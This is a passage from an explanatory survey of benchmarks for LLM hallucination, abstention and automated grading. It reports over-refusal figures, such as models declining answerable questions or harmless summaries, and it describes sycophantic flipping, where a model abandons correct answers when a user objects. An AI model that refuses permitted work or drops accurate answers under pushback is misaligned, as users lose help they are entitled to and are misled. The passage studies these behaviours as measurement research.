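False premises in real questions are often harder to notice than one about a Mars division. CREPE, an earlier benchmark, uses questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, and about a quarter of them contain a false presupposition. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tests models on 500 questions with false presuppositions and 500 sound ones from the same forum. When asked whether each question was sound, the models mostly answered yes for both kinds. Qwen 2.5 7B's average score was 0.93 for the sound questions and 0.84 for the others, a difference too small for the score to be much use as a filter.

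### Missing or flawed evidence

When a model has to answer from a document, the tester can make a question unanswerable by changing the document. Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, do this in six ways:

| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing information | The question asks who the CEO is, but the text describes only the company's products |
| False premise | The question asks why the Mars division failed, but the text says there isn't one |
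| Contradiction | One sentence gives revenue as $10 million and another as $12 million |
| Ambiguity | The question asks for the bat's weight, but the text mentions a baseball bat and an animal |
| Wrong level of detail | The question asks for the average salary, but the text gives the pay of only two of the fifty employees |
| Not a factual question | The question asks whether a share is a good investment, but the text gives only its price |

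They began with 100 questions that every leading model they tested could answer from a Wikipedia passage. Four language models then altered the question or the passage, following 176 recipes, and all four had to approve each result. A human expert accepted 93.1% of a sample. The finished set has 1,600 items. A second set has 1,506 items and gives ten passages per question, some of them irrelevant.

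Each flaw comes in three strengths. At medium and high strength, the model should refuse to answer. At low strength, the text is a little confusing but a careful reader can still answer, so these items serve as controls. Without them, GPT-4o would look about five times as reliable as o4-mini on the Wikipedia set, because it answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, while o4-mini answered 21.5%. But GPT-4o also refused 62.8% of the questions it should have answered, compared with 17.8% for o4-mini.

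These over-refusal rates probably don't apply to ordinary questions about documents. The controls are deliberately confusing, and the prompt lists possible reasons for refusing, which may encourage refusals. Every model could answer the 100 questions before the changes.

The headline measure, refusal accuracy, is also easy to misread. A model gets credit only if it refuses and gives the right reason from a fixed list, so it can score low even if it rarely answers unanswerable questions. GPT-4o refused nearly all the unanswerable Wikipedia questions but gave the right reason in only 54.1% of its refusals, so its refusal accuracy was about 52%. The best model on the Wikipedia set, Claude 4 Sonnet, scored 73.0%, and no model reached 50% on the ten-passage set.

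Some of the wrong reasons models give for refusing are harmless. If a document gives two of fifty salaries, a model might decline to give the average because information is missing. That is a fair explanation to a user, but the benchmark expects the code for "wrong level of detail". No model scored above about 31% on this category, partly because models used "missing information" as a catch-all. The same habit probably inflates their scores on questions where information really is missing, which ranged from 76% to 98% on the Wikipedia set. The rate of missed refusals is more useful to someone who only wants to know whether a model will invent an answer.

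### Questions that nobody can answer yet

Some questions have no known answer because the event hasn't happened, such as which country will win the 2050 World Cup, or because researchers haven't solved the problem. Muhamed and colleagues describe two earlier benchmarks of this type, KUQ and the Known Unknowns task in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. Both test whether a model recognises that nobody knows the answer.

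Questions whose answers are not yet known are the easiest to write, but they go out of date. The right reply changes when a match ends or someone publishes a proof, and a model with newer training data may then lose a point for giving the correct result. Replies other than abstention can also be reasonable. A user who asks who will win an election may want the current polls, and a clearly labelled forecast is more helpful than "nobody knows". A grader that counts every substantive reply as a hallucination would penalise that forecast.

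### TruthfulQA and common misconceptions

TruthfulQA, a 2021 benchmark often grouped with these tests, measures a different failure. Its 817 questions test whether a model repeats falsehoods that many people have written. One is what happens to you if you eat watermelon seeds. The true answer is that they pass through the digestive system, and the tempting one is that they grow in the stomach. "Entermolecule chemistry" has no such popular falsehood to repeat, and a model that describes it has to make something up, so a model could learn to reject every well-known myth and still fail this kind of test.

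TruthfulQA was a useful test when models often repeated such myths. It no longer separates strong models from weak ones, at least in its multiple-choice form. Şenol (2026) gave that version to 11 models in *When Should LLMs Abstain?* Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, chose the right option 89.1% of the time, compared with 89.0% for GPT-5.5 and 89.2% for Claude 5 Sonnet.

There are several possible reasons. The questions and answers have been public since 2021, so models have probably seen them in training. Choosing a true statement from a list is also easier than producing one. Eight of the 11 models scored between 89.0% and 89.2%. Such different models are unlikely to score so similarly because of ability alone, so the remaining errors may come from the questions or the way Şenol scored them.

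### Why each test needs answerable questions

A program that replies "I don't know" to everything would have a hallucination rate of 0% on any set of only unanswerable questions. A single instruction can make a real model behave almost the same way. In *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, Hintsanen (2026) gave GPT-4o 100 questions from TruthfulQA with no documents and counted any answer as a hallucination. The model answered all 100. When told to abstain if it lacked evidence, it answered none, so its hallucination rate fell from 100% to 0%.

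The instruction had given the model no information about watermelon seeds. The original questions have true answers, so some of the replies that Hintsanen counted as hallucinations were probably correct. In a separate test of 50 items, the same kind of instruction made GPT-4o refuse to answer one of the ten questions it could have answered from the supplied text. Ten questions are too few to estimate a rate, but the result shows that such an instruction can cause unnecessary refusals, which the first test couldn't detect.

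PhantomBench's main results, taken alone, have the same weakness. To check for it, Jung and Gonen also asked about common real terms and names. Most models abstained much more often on the invented ones, so they were distinguishing between the two to some extent. But the three small models that abstained most on invented names, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, also tended to abstain more on real ones, so some of their apparent caution was a general reluctance to answer. The same problem affects methods that train models to abstain, since a drop in errors alone doesn't show whether a model has become more discerning or just answers less often. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) argues that checking every question for false premises makes a model worse at general question answering if the check is weak.

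The answerable questions also have to resemble the unanswerable ones. In SelfAware, an older benchmark, the two groups differ in genre and vocabulary, so a program could tell them apart by style alone. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* finds that methods that separated the two groups almost perfectly owed most of their success to these differences. CREPE avoids much of this problem by taking all its questions from one forum. RefusalBench goes further by making answerable and unanswerable versions of the same original questions.

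Even good controls apply only to the task they test. Apple's model declined one of the 150 answerable questions, but when Pandey and colleagues asked it to summarise 310 harmless texts, such as emails and news articles, it refused 18.4% of them. The other three models refused none. A buyer who saw only the question-answering controls would underestimate how often Apple's model refuses to summarise.

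### From invented names to ordinary use

How much a failure matters depends partly on how often users ask such questions. If 1% of 1,000 questions have a false premise, a model that invents answers to 69% of them, as Apple's model did, will invent about seven answers. If a quarter have a false premise, as in the Reddit forum, it will invent about 170. Hardly anyone will ask about entermolecule chemistry, but people do misremember the names of drugs, laws and books.

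Jung and Gonen argue that invented names are also useful as stand-ins for rare real ones. They compared eight models' abstention rates on invented names with their rates on real names that appear in Dolma no more than 15 times. Across models and question types, the two rates had a correlation of 0.76, compared with 0.32 between invented and common names. A model that rarely abstains on invented names will therefore probably answer questions about rare real ones too.

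Questions about invented names are useful evidence of a model's willingness to answer, but they don't give its error rate on rare names. A model could abstain equally often on an invented disease and a rare one and still give mostly accurate answers about the rare one, while any description of the invented disease is wrong.

Invented names may also be easier to reject than obscure real ones. "Entermolecule" looks odd, and the human raters found the invented names of events and works less specific than rare real ones. A model may have read one page about an obscure real conference, enough to make the name familiar but not enough to supply the date or the organisers, and it may make those up. A model could therefore score well on invented names and still have a high error rate on obscure ones. HalluHard, the benchmark of long conversations, compares the two kinds of item directly.

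Web search would probably widen this difference. Jung and Gonen noticed that recent versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude often search before answering, and that this helps them abstain on invented names, probably because the search finds nothing. But a search for a rare real term may return a page or two, and the model can still add false details. Some organisations, including hospitals, may be unable to send their questions to a search engine for privacy reasons, so their models would have to recognise false names without search.

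## Stress tests with long conversations, pushback and repetition

Most benchmarks use each question once, in a new conversation, and grade the first reply. People also ask chatbots follow-up questions, dispute their answers, paste in long documents and send the same request many times. Some tests recreate these conditions. Their questions usually have good answers, and the difficulty comes from the conditions in which the model has to answer them.

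### HalluHard's three-turn conversations

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests models in conversations with three turns, each a question and a reply. The benchmark has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, scientific research and medicine, and 200 on coding. A second language model plays the user and writes two follow-up questions based on the conversation so far. At each turn, the model being tested receives the whole conversation and an instruction to cite a source for its factual claims.

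Most of the legal questions come from an earlier study of AI legal research tools. In one question, a mechanic is on trial for assaulting a nurse, and a witness wants to testify that the mechanic said the night before that he was going to visit his mother 1,000 miles away. The question is whether the testimony is admissible. Fan and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to write the research questions from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023. Half of the papers had 5 to 30 citations, and half had more than 1,000. The medical questions come from published clinical guidelines. The coding questions cover Python and three less common languages, R, Scala and Elixir.

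HalluHard's project website, *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard*, shows an example conversation. The user asks what it means for a language model to hallucinate, then asks for a straightforward benchmark. The model suggests SimpleQA and cites the correct paper, but wrongly adds that the benchmark's questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". The SimpleQA paper requires answers that do not change over time. The user then asks about longer answers, and the error is never corrected.

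### Checking the source and the claim

Fan and colleagues use 100 of the opening questions in each of three fields, law, research and medicine, and check up to five claims from each reply, for a maximum of 1,500 claims per field. A judge searches the web for the cited source, reads the full text where it can, including PDFs, and makes two checks. The reference check fails if the source does not exist or if any detail of the citation is wrong, such as the year. The content check fails if the source supports only part of the claim. The SimpleQA example passes the first check and fails the second. The hallucination rate is the share of checked claims that fail either check.

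The judge considers only claims that come with a citation, so an unsupported statement without one does not affect the rate. In this respect the measure is closer to citation precision than to citation recall.

Programmers rarely cite sources for code, so for coding the judge checks for invented software. A reply fails if it installs a package that does not exist, imports something a package does not contain, or calls a function that does not exist. For example, `pandas.read_jsonl` looks like a real file-reading function, but the Python library pandas does not have it. The rate for coding is the share of replies with at least one such error.

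The table gives hallucination rates for some of the 17 configurations that Fan and colleagues tested. "Thinking" means the model reasoned before answering. The last column averages the rates for the four fields, three of which are measured per claim and one per reply.

| Model | Coding | Medicine | Research | Law | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 71.0% | 95.3% | 96.9% | 77.3% | 85.1% |
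| GPT-5 | 50.3% | 92.8% | 91.1% | 52.8% | 71.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 36.8% | 72.7% | 79.4% | 46.4% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 32.2% | 74.0% | 75.3% | 33.5% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking, with search | 15.8% | 48.8% | 52.6% | 35.6% | 38.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.5% | 95.7% | 92.9% | 67.1% | 79.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 25.7% | 85.6% | 84.0% | 44.8% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 29.0% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 33.0% | 30.2% |
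| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.7% | 85.9% | 84.1% | 46.0% | 61.9% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 74.6% | 88.1% | 88.6% | 55.7% | 76.8% |

Opus 4.5's 84% rate in research counts a true claim as a failure if the model attached it to the wrong paper, so it does not measure how much of what the model wrote about science was false. Without search, the model has to recall both a fact and a paper that states it. The judge also makes mistakes. On about 120 claims, it agreed with human annotators on 97.0% of references but only 87.9% of content. All the models date from 2025, so the figures are better evidence of which conditions cause errors than of how often current models make them.

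### What web search changed

Search cut Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate from 60.0% to 30.2%, with most of the improvement in research and medicine. Its rate in coding was slightly higher with search, as was GPT-5.2 thinking's rate in law, but both differences are small enough to be chance. HalluHard's website gives a rate of about 30% for the best versions of both Claude and GPT with search, but the GPT model's average in the paper is 38.2%.

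For research questions, Fan and colleagues report reference failures and content failures separately. Search cut Opus 4.5's reference failures from 38.6% to 7.0% of claims, and its content failures from 83.9% to 29.5%. The two rates overlap because a paper that does not exist cannot support a claim. The last column of the next table, calculated from the published rates, removes the overlap by covering only claims whose reference was correct.

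| Model | Reference failures | Content failures | Unsupported claims among those with a correct reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | 66% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking, with search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 24% |

Without search, 38.6% of Opus 4.5's claims had a bad reference and another 45.4% had a correct reference that did not support the claim, so 84.0% failed at least one check. Among claims with a correct reference, 74% were not supported by it without search, compared with 24% with search.

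Search therefore made Opus 4.5 much more accurate about real papers, in addition to removing invented ones. GPT-5.2 improved less. When it had search and cited a paper correctly, about half the time the paper still did not support the claim.

Fan and colleagues suggest two reasons for the remaining content failures. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results, so a model might have had only an abstract or a short extract. The models also chose different sources, with Claude citing more encyclopedic pages and GPT more research papers. Encyclopedia pages are easier to read and report correctly, which may partly explain Claude's lower failure rate. A scientist might prefer the research papers, but the benchmark does not score source quality.

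Fan and colleagues could test search only with the GPT and Claude models. Gemini's search returned links that the judge could not open, and the open-weight models had no built-in search.

### Model size and reasoning effort

Larger models generally hallucinated less. The average hallucination rate fell from 85.1% for GPT-5 nano to 75.9% for GPT-5 mini and 71.8% for GPT-5, and Anthropic's three models showed the same pattern. In medicine, however, the rate was 92.7% for GPT-5 mini and 92.8% for GPT-5, although Fan and colleagues describe the improvement within the GPT-5 family as consistent across all four fields. Size helped much more in law and coding than in research and medicine, where nearly every model without search failed on most claims.

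Reasoning helped some models. In law, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% without reasoning, 28.8% with low effort, 33.5% with medium effort and 25.7% with high effort. Most of the gain came from turning reasoning on. Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at three levels of effort. DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its ordinary one, at 76.8% compared with 75.8%.

Fan and colleagues think more reasoning may fail to help because it leads to longer, more detailed answers, which give a model more chances to be wrong. In law, GPT-5.2 cited 920 different sources at high effort, compared with 647 without reasoning. The judge checks at most five claims per reply. This keeps the rate from favouring short answers, but the rate therefore does not measure how many errors the whole reply contains.

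### Errors that return in later turns

In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose as conversations went on. Fan and colleagues argue that this happens because a model's earlier mistakes become part of its input. Once an invented case is in the conversation, the model may treat it as an established source and cite it again. Researchers call this self-conditioning.

Fan and colleagues counted how many of the wrong references in first replies to research questions appeared again later. GPT-5.2 repeated 34 of 166 (about 20%) and Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256 (about 4%). The other models they checked had rates between these two or slightly below the lower one. Most wrong references appeared only once, so repeated references alone probably do not explain the rise. A model could also build on an earlier false claim without citing the same source.

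The follow-up questions are another possible cause. The model playing the user has instructions to be specific, and a question about one exception to a legal rule may need a more obscure source than a question about the rule itself. To separate these causes, a tester could correct the errors in the first reply, ask the same follow-up question and see whether the rate still rises.

In coding, the hallucination rate fell in later turns. Fan and colleagues found that these conversations usually begin with a broad request to build something, then narrow to fixing one function or handling one unusual case. A model repairing existing code has fewer chances to invent a package. Narrower questions may therefore be easier for models in coding but harder in law or medicine.

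The programming language also mattered. GPT-5's rate was 28.7% in Python but 63.3% in Scala, and most of the other models also did best in Python. Python is far more common, so models have seen many more examples of it.

### Obscure facts and invented ones

Tests with invented names don't show whether models find it harder to recognise something fake or to admit they know little about something real. Fan and colleagues compared the two with a separate set of 350 short questions. For art and research, they used the same question templates for real and invented items. One question asks for the dimensions of *Surface 6*, a real work by Abir Karmakar. Another asks which gallery represents *Fragments of the Lost Meridian*, an invented artwork. The real research papers had fewer than 50 citations each.

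Models abstained more often on the invented items and gave more wrong answers about the obscure real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that a model has usually seen some trace of a real but obscure work, so it has a small chance of guessing correctly, whereas an invented title leaves no consistent trace. This supports the suspicion that a model can score well on invented names and still often be wrong about rare real ones. But the questions about real items were very hard, since few people who know an artwork could give its dimensions. The results therefore provide little evidence about easier questions on the same subjects.

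The effect of reasoning again differed between developers. GPT-5.2 abstained considerably more with reasoning than without it, especially on the obscure real items, while DeepSeek's models tended to abstain less. Models also abstained much more in this short-answer test than in the long conversations. A model that abstains when asked for a single fact may therefore include a doubtful one in a long explanation.

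### When the user disputes a correct answer

HalluHard's follow-up questions are meant to build on the previous reply, not to challenge it. In a pushback test, the tester asks a question, waits for a correct answer and then objects with something like "I don't think that's right." If the model then gives a wrong answer, it has flipped. Researchers treat this as a form of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy.

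The flip rate is the share of challenged correct answers that the model abandons. A change in overall accuracy is a poor substitute because corrected wrong answers offset abandoned correct ones. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the tester disputes every answer. The model abandons 120 of its correct answers and corrects 90 of its 200 wrong ones. Its flip rate is 15%, but its accuracy falls only from 80% to 77%.

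Challenging wrong answers is still useful as a control, because a model that never changed its answers would have a flip rate of 0% but would also fail to accept any valid correction. A careful tester would also repeat some questions without disputing the answer, because models sometimes change their answers for no apparent reason, and those changes should not count as giving in to the user.

The form of the objection matters as well. "Are you sure?" gives the model no new information, whereas "My doctor told me the dose is 50 mg" gives it a specific claim and a reason to believe it, which might lead a sensible person to reconsider. A flip rate is therefore hard to interpret without the exact wording of the objection. The tester also has to decide how to count a model that replaces a correct answer with "I'm not certain", which is less useful but not false.

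### Long inputs

Longer inputs may also explain the rising error rates in HalluHard, because by the third turn of a conversation the model's input contains two earlier questions and two long answers. In the tests with supplied documents, Vectara's rates generally rose with length, but in RAGTruth length mattered for only one of the three tasks.

These comparisons use different documents at different lengths, and a long technical manual may be harder than a short news story for reasons other than length. A cleaner test would keep the question and the relevant passage the same, add increasing amounts of irrelevant text, and measure the share of the model's claims that the passage supports at each length. It would also vary the passage's position, since a model might overlook it in some places.

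Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench* tests a narrower problem, using 204 questions to measure whether a model invents evidence for a metric that the target document does not contain. The test places blocks of other text, called haystacks, at the beginning, middle and end of the context window, which is the amount of text a model can take in at once. In results updated in August 2026, GPT-5.5 was 98.1% accurate, Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4%. Claude Fable 5 scored 100%, but it ran as an agent, so its result is not directly comparable.

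Long inputs do not make every strong model invent evidence. The averages do not show how much of Opus 4.8's 18.6% failure rate comes from length, because they do not compare the same questions with shorter inputs. The test also needs a control with metrics that are present in the input. HALC-Bench comes from an industry analyst, so it is weaker evidence than a peer-reviewed study.

### From one correct run to a hundred

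A benchmark score usually measures how often a model succeeds on a single attempt. Someone who uses the model for the same job every day needs it to succeed every time. If runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that all n succeed is pⁿ. A model that is 99% reliable per run therefore has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of getting 100 runs all correct.

| Reliability per run | 4 correct runs | 10 correct runs | 100 correct runs |
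|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.0% | 90.5% |
| 99% | 96.1% | 90.4% | 36.6% |
| 97% | 88.5% | 73.7% | 4.8% |
| 95% | 81.5% | 59.9% | 0.6% |

To have a 95% chance of 100 correct runs, a model could fail only about once in 1,950 runs.

Real runs may not be independent. A model with 99% accuracy might fail at random on 1% of all attempts, in which case the table applies. Or it might always fail on the same 1% of tasks and never on the rest, so the user could learn which tasks to avoid. Single-attempt accuracy is the same in both cases, so the tester has to repeat the questions to tell them apart.

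### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind released a benchmark built around this problem in November 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) uses 544 easy prompts, some with images, in families of four closely related prompts. One prompt asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

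Kelly and colleagues distinguish what a model can do at its best from what it does every time. Pass@4 gives credit if at least one of four attempts is correct, while pass^4 requires all four to be correct. If a model answers a prompt correctly 97% of the time and its attempts are independent, its pass@4 is more than 99.999% and its pass^4 is 88.5%. Their main measure, family pass^4, also requires the model to be consistent across the related prompts in a family.

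The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt. All five reached 100% on family pass@4 but averaged 85.8% on family pass^4. Across all 18 models, the gap between the two family measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Models with large gaps were capable of solving most of these problems but did not do so consistently.

In *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, Rojas (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4%, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Rojas concludes that the best model still fails about one easy question in 13 on repeated tries. But that figure comes from the 7.6% of question families Astra failed, and one wrong answer can be enough to fail a family, so the share of individual answers that were wrong is much smaller. With only 136 families, the score also has a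 margin of error of roughly four or five points either way, so small differences in rank mean little.

The prompts are easy for people, but they are not a representative sample of easy prompts. Kelly and colleagues kept an original prompt only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They also wanted failures that people would find surprising, and they drew their first examples from widely shared social media posts. Models therefore probably fail less often on ordinary simple questions. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that leading models improved significantly on the benchmark in the six months before its release, and invites the public to submit new questions that models still get wrong.

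Only some of the failures are hallucinations. A model that counts five mugs without steam in a picture that shows four has made a false claim about the picture. But 52 of the prompts test whether a model follows restrictions on its answer, and a model can break one without making a false claim. Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than with text and symbols. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how often a model would invent a date or a citation, though they show how much a single-attempt score can miss.

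### Full Fact's daily questions

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from its 2026 benchmark, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions about public life every day for ten weeks. That would come to about 1,540 answers per chatbot. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact's staff compared the replies with answers they had prepared and assessed them on five criteria: factuality, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and civic responsibility, which includes balance on political questions.

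The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, and on some of the more sensitive ones, none repeated the central false claim. They were clearly inconsistent in only a handful of cases, including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer. More often, chatbots presented old figures or policies as current. Several also gave a single rule for the whole United Kingdom when England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have different ones, so a reader in Scotland could end up following the English rule.

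Twenty-two questions are too few to estimate an overall error rate, but repeating them daily can reveal errors that a single test would miss, because a chatbot might answer correctly one day and incorrectly the next. It can also give the same wrong answer every day, which is why Full Fact assesses factuality and timeliness separately from consistency. For example, if the government changes a benefit rate halfway through the ten weeks, a chatbot that keeps giving the old rate is consistent but no longer correct.

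## How far automated graders can be trusted

Most of the rates in the preceding sections come from judge models, which testers use mainly because human grading is slow and expensive. FACTS Grounding has 1,719 prompts, so comparing 15 models means checking 25,785 long answers against their source documents.

Testers validate a judge by counting how often its verdicts differ from people's on the same sample of answers. This treats the people's verdicts as correct, although people also disagree with each other. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) reports a check in which two graduate students labelled 200 claims from the FActScore dataset as true or false and agreed on 73% of them. The judge, GPT-5 nano, agreed with one student on 76.5% and with the other on 77%. The paper counts this in the judge's favour, but matching the students' agreement with each other is a weak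 standard because they differed on more than a quarter of the claims.

### The judges of FACTS Grounding v2

Cheng and colleagues tested possible judges on 320 answers that people had already rated. They published only percentages, but these are precise enough to reconstruct the counts. By this reconstruction, people rated 252 answers as grounded and 68 as ungrounded. The table shows the reconstructed results for the two judges that the benchmark now uses, both with the newer (v2) prompt.

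| | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ungrounded answers flagged, out of 68 | 46 | 33 |
| Grounded answers flagged, out of 252 | 69 | 42 |
| All answers flagged, out of 320 | 115 | 75 |
| Detection rate | 67.6% | 48.5% |
| False-alarm rate | 27.4% | 16.7% |
| Ungrounded answers according to the judge | 36% | 23% |
| Ungrounded answers according to people | 21% | 21% |

A judge's detection rate is the share of ungrounded answers it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of grounded answers it flags. GPT-5 flagged 36% of the answers as ungrounded, while people found 21%, and 60% of its flags were false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged a total much closer to the human one, but only because its 35 misses and 42 false alarms nearly cancelled out. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, Gemini would flag about 18% of the answers from a model that was ungrounded 5% of the time.

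The two judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with people on 72% and 76% of the sample, less than the 79% that a program accepting every answer would have scored. Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of the original judges, agreed on 81% but caught only 10 of the 68 ungrounded answers. Cheng and colleagues therefore chose judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on grounded and ungrounded answers. That was sensible, because a judge that rarely finds errors is of little use. But the top three combinations of judge and prompt scored within half a point of each other, and with only 68 ungrounded answers, GPT-5's true detection rate could be from about 56% to 78%.

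The wording of the judge's instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. For the first version of the benchmark, Jacovi and colleagues tried seven prompts with each judge. GPT-4o missed 18% of the ungrounded answers with one prompt and 98% with another. The prompt that missed 18% also made it reject 39% of the grounded answers, so they chose a third prompt, which reduced wrong rejections to 17% but raised misses to 32%.

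### Correcting a judge's rate

If testers know a judge's error rates, they can estimate the true rate from the one it reports. The judge flags some answers correctly and others by mistake, so:

observed rate = true rate × detection rate + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose the GPT-5 judge flags 30% of a new model's answers as ungrounded. Correcting for the judge's errors gives an ungrounded rate of (30 − 27.4) / (67.6 − 27.4), or about 6.5%. If 65 of 1,000 answers are ungrounded, the judge correctly flags about 44 of them and wrongly flags about 256 of the 935 grounded ones, so about 85% of its 300 flags are false alarms.

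This calculation shows how far a raw rate can be from the true one, though it doesn't apply directly to published FACTS Grounding scores, which average two judges and also count evasive answers as failures. With these error rates, the GPT-5 judge overstates the rate for any model whose true rate is below about 46%. It also shrinks the differences between models, though it keeps them in the right order. Two models with true rates of 10% and 20% would appear to have rates of 31% and 35%.

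Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction, which epidemiologists developed for imperfect diagnostic tests. They also give a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty from both the answers the judge graded and the smaller sample that people graded. For the 6.5% example, with all 1,719 prompts, their formula gives a 95% interval from 0% to about 20%. Most of the width comes from uncertainty about the false-alarm rate, which was estimated from 252 answers. An unlimited number of extra prompts would reduce the margin only from about 14 points to 13, so having people grade more answers would help more.

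### When the correction fails

The correction assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on the new model's answers as on the validation sample. Lee and colleagues show that it still works when the share of correct answers changes, as long as those error rates stay the same. But the error rates may well change, because one model's errors can be subtler than another's, or its correct answers harder to check. If GPT-5's false-alarm rate on the new model's answers were 20% instead of 27.4%, the same observed 30% would correspond to a true rate of 21%, not 6.5%. An observed rate below 27.4% would give a negative estimate, which could happen by chance or because the assumption is wrong.

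Correcting for an automated judge's errors can make a wrong comparison worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compares two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, where the right answers are known. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, made it appear 12.7 points less accurate. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates made it appear 33 points less accurate, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points that excluded the true difference.

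The cause was the formula's divisor, which is the judge's detection rate minus its false-alarm rate. The divisor is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses at random. For Mistral Large, it was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, and dividing by a small number magnifies any mismatch. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the new interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

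Biology was an extreme case, but the GPT-5 judge's value of 0.40 in FACTS Grounding is too low to rule out a similar problem. In mathematics, Mistral Large scored 0.40 on one model and 0.52 on the other. The two models were only 0.3 points apart in that subject, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

Fiedler had better results with PPI++, a method that starts from a human-graded sample of each model's own answers and uses the judge only to refine the estimate. In biology, it put Gemma ahead, though by about 15 points instead of 4.8. But people have to grade a new sample for every model, which loses part of the saving from using a judge.

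### Comparing a short answer with a reference

Judges do much better when they only have to decide whether a short answer matches a known one. In *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions whose answers are lists, human graders and the judge, GPT-OSS 120B, agreed on whether an item was correct for 92.8% of 3,313 list items. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.79. The reconstructed counts for GPT-5 in FACTS Grounding give a kappa of 0.32.

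The difference comes mostly from the task. A judge grades the harmonica question from FACTS Parametric by comparing a name with "Tommy Morgan". To grade a long summary, it has to check every sentence against thousands of words and decide which inferences are reasonable. Judge error therefore matters less for FACTS Parametric and AA-Omniscience than for tests of long answers. Cheng and colleagues also graded the FACTS Parametric answers with a panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Grok 4, and found the same ranking as with Gemini 2.5 Pro alone.

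A reference list can also help with longer text. Monperrus listed the false claims he had found across a set of biographies of himself, then gave the list to five judges and asked which claims appeared in each biography. The weakest judge, GPT-4o mini, found 34% of them, and only a quarter of its reports were right. Gemini 3 Pro found 87.5%, and nearly 99% of its reports were right. The test covered only one man, and the method can't detect a false claim that isn't already on the list.

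### Finding subtle errors without a reference

Detection rates vary widely when the judge has no list of known errors. *Delulu* (2026) asked models whether code completions were correct, after researchers had verified the answers by running the code and having people review it. Claude Opus 4.5 missed about 6% of the faulty completions. *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) tested judges on a mental-health chatbot's replies, and the GPT models missed 90.7% of the hallucinations. The reasoning model o3 found every omission, but fewer than one in five of the omissions it reported were real.

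Hallucinations in code may be easier to grade because a grader can check whether a function exists, whereas people may disagree about whether a sympathetic reply misrepresents what a user said. Ordinary conversations seem to fall between the two in difficulty. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) tested how well six models detect hallucinations in real chats. The best model found 72% of them, and only two found more than half.

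Tamber and colleagues found that automated judges are more accurate when given examples marked by humans. On the difficult FaithBench summaries, the best judge without examples, o3-mini, had a balanced accuracy of 68.8%. With the examples that FaithJudge supplies, this rose to 84.0%, and it caught 81% of the unfaithful summaries while wrongly flagging 13% of the faithful ones. The method only works for articles that people have already annotated, so it suits a fixed benchmark better than daily checks of a company's new answers.

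These percentages can't be used to rank judges. Belikova and Rykov (2026) point out in *Mycelium* that detection benchmarks differ in whether the errors arose naturally or were inserted by researchers, which errors count, and whether the judge has to flag a whole answer, a claim or particular words. In one of their examples, the same detector output scores from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the benchmark marks errors by character, word, entity or sentence. Even people rarely mark exactly the same words. When Belikova and Rykov scored each annotator's marks against the majority of the others, the average exact-match score was only 0.29.

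Most of these judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may find more errors. But the models being graded also improve, and if they stop making obvious errors, the remaining errors will be harder for any judge to find.

### Judges that favour their own family

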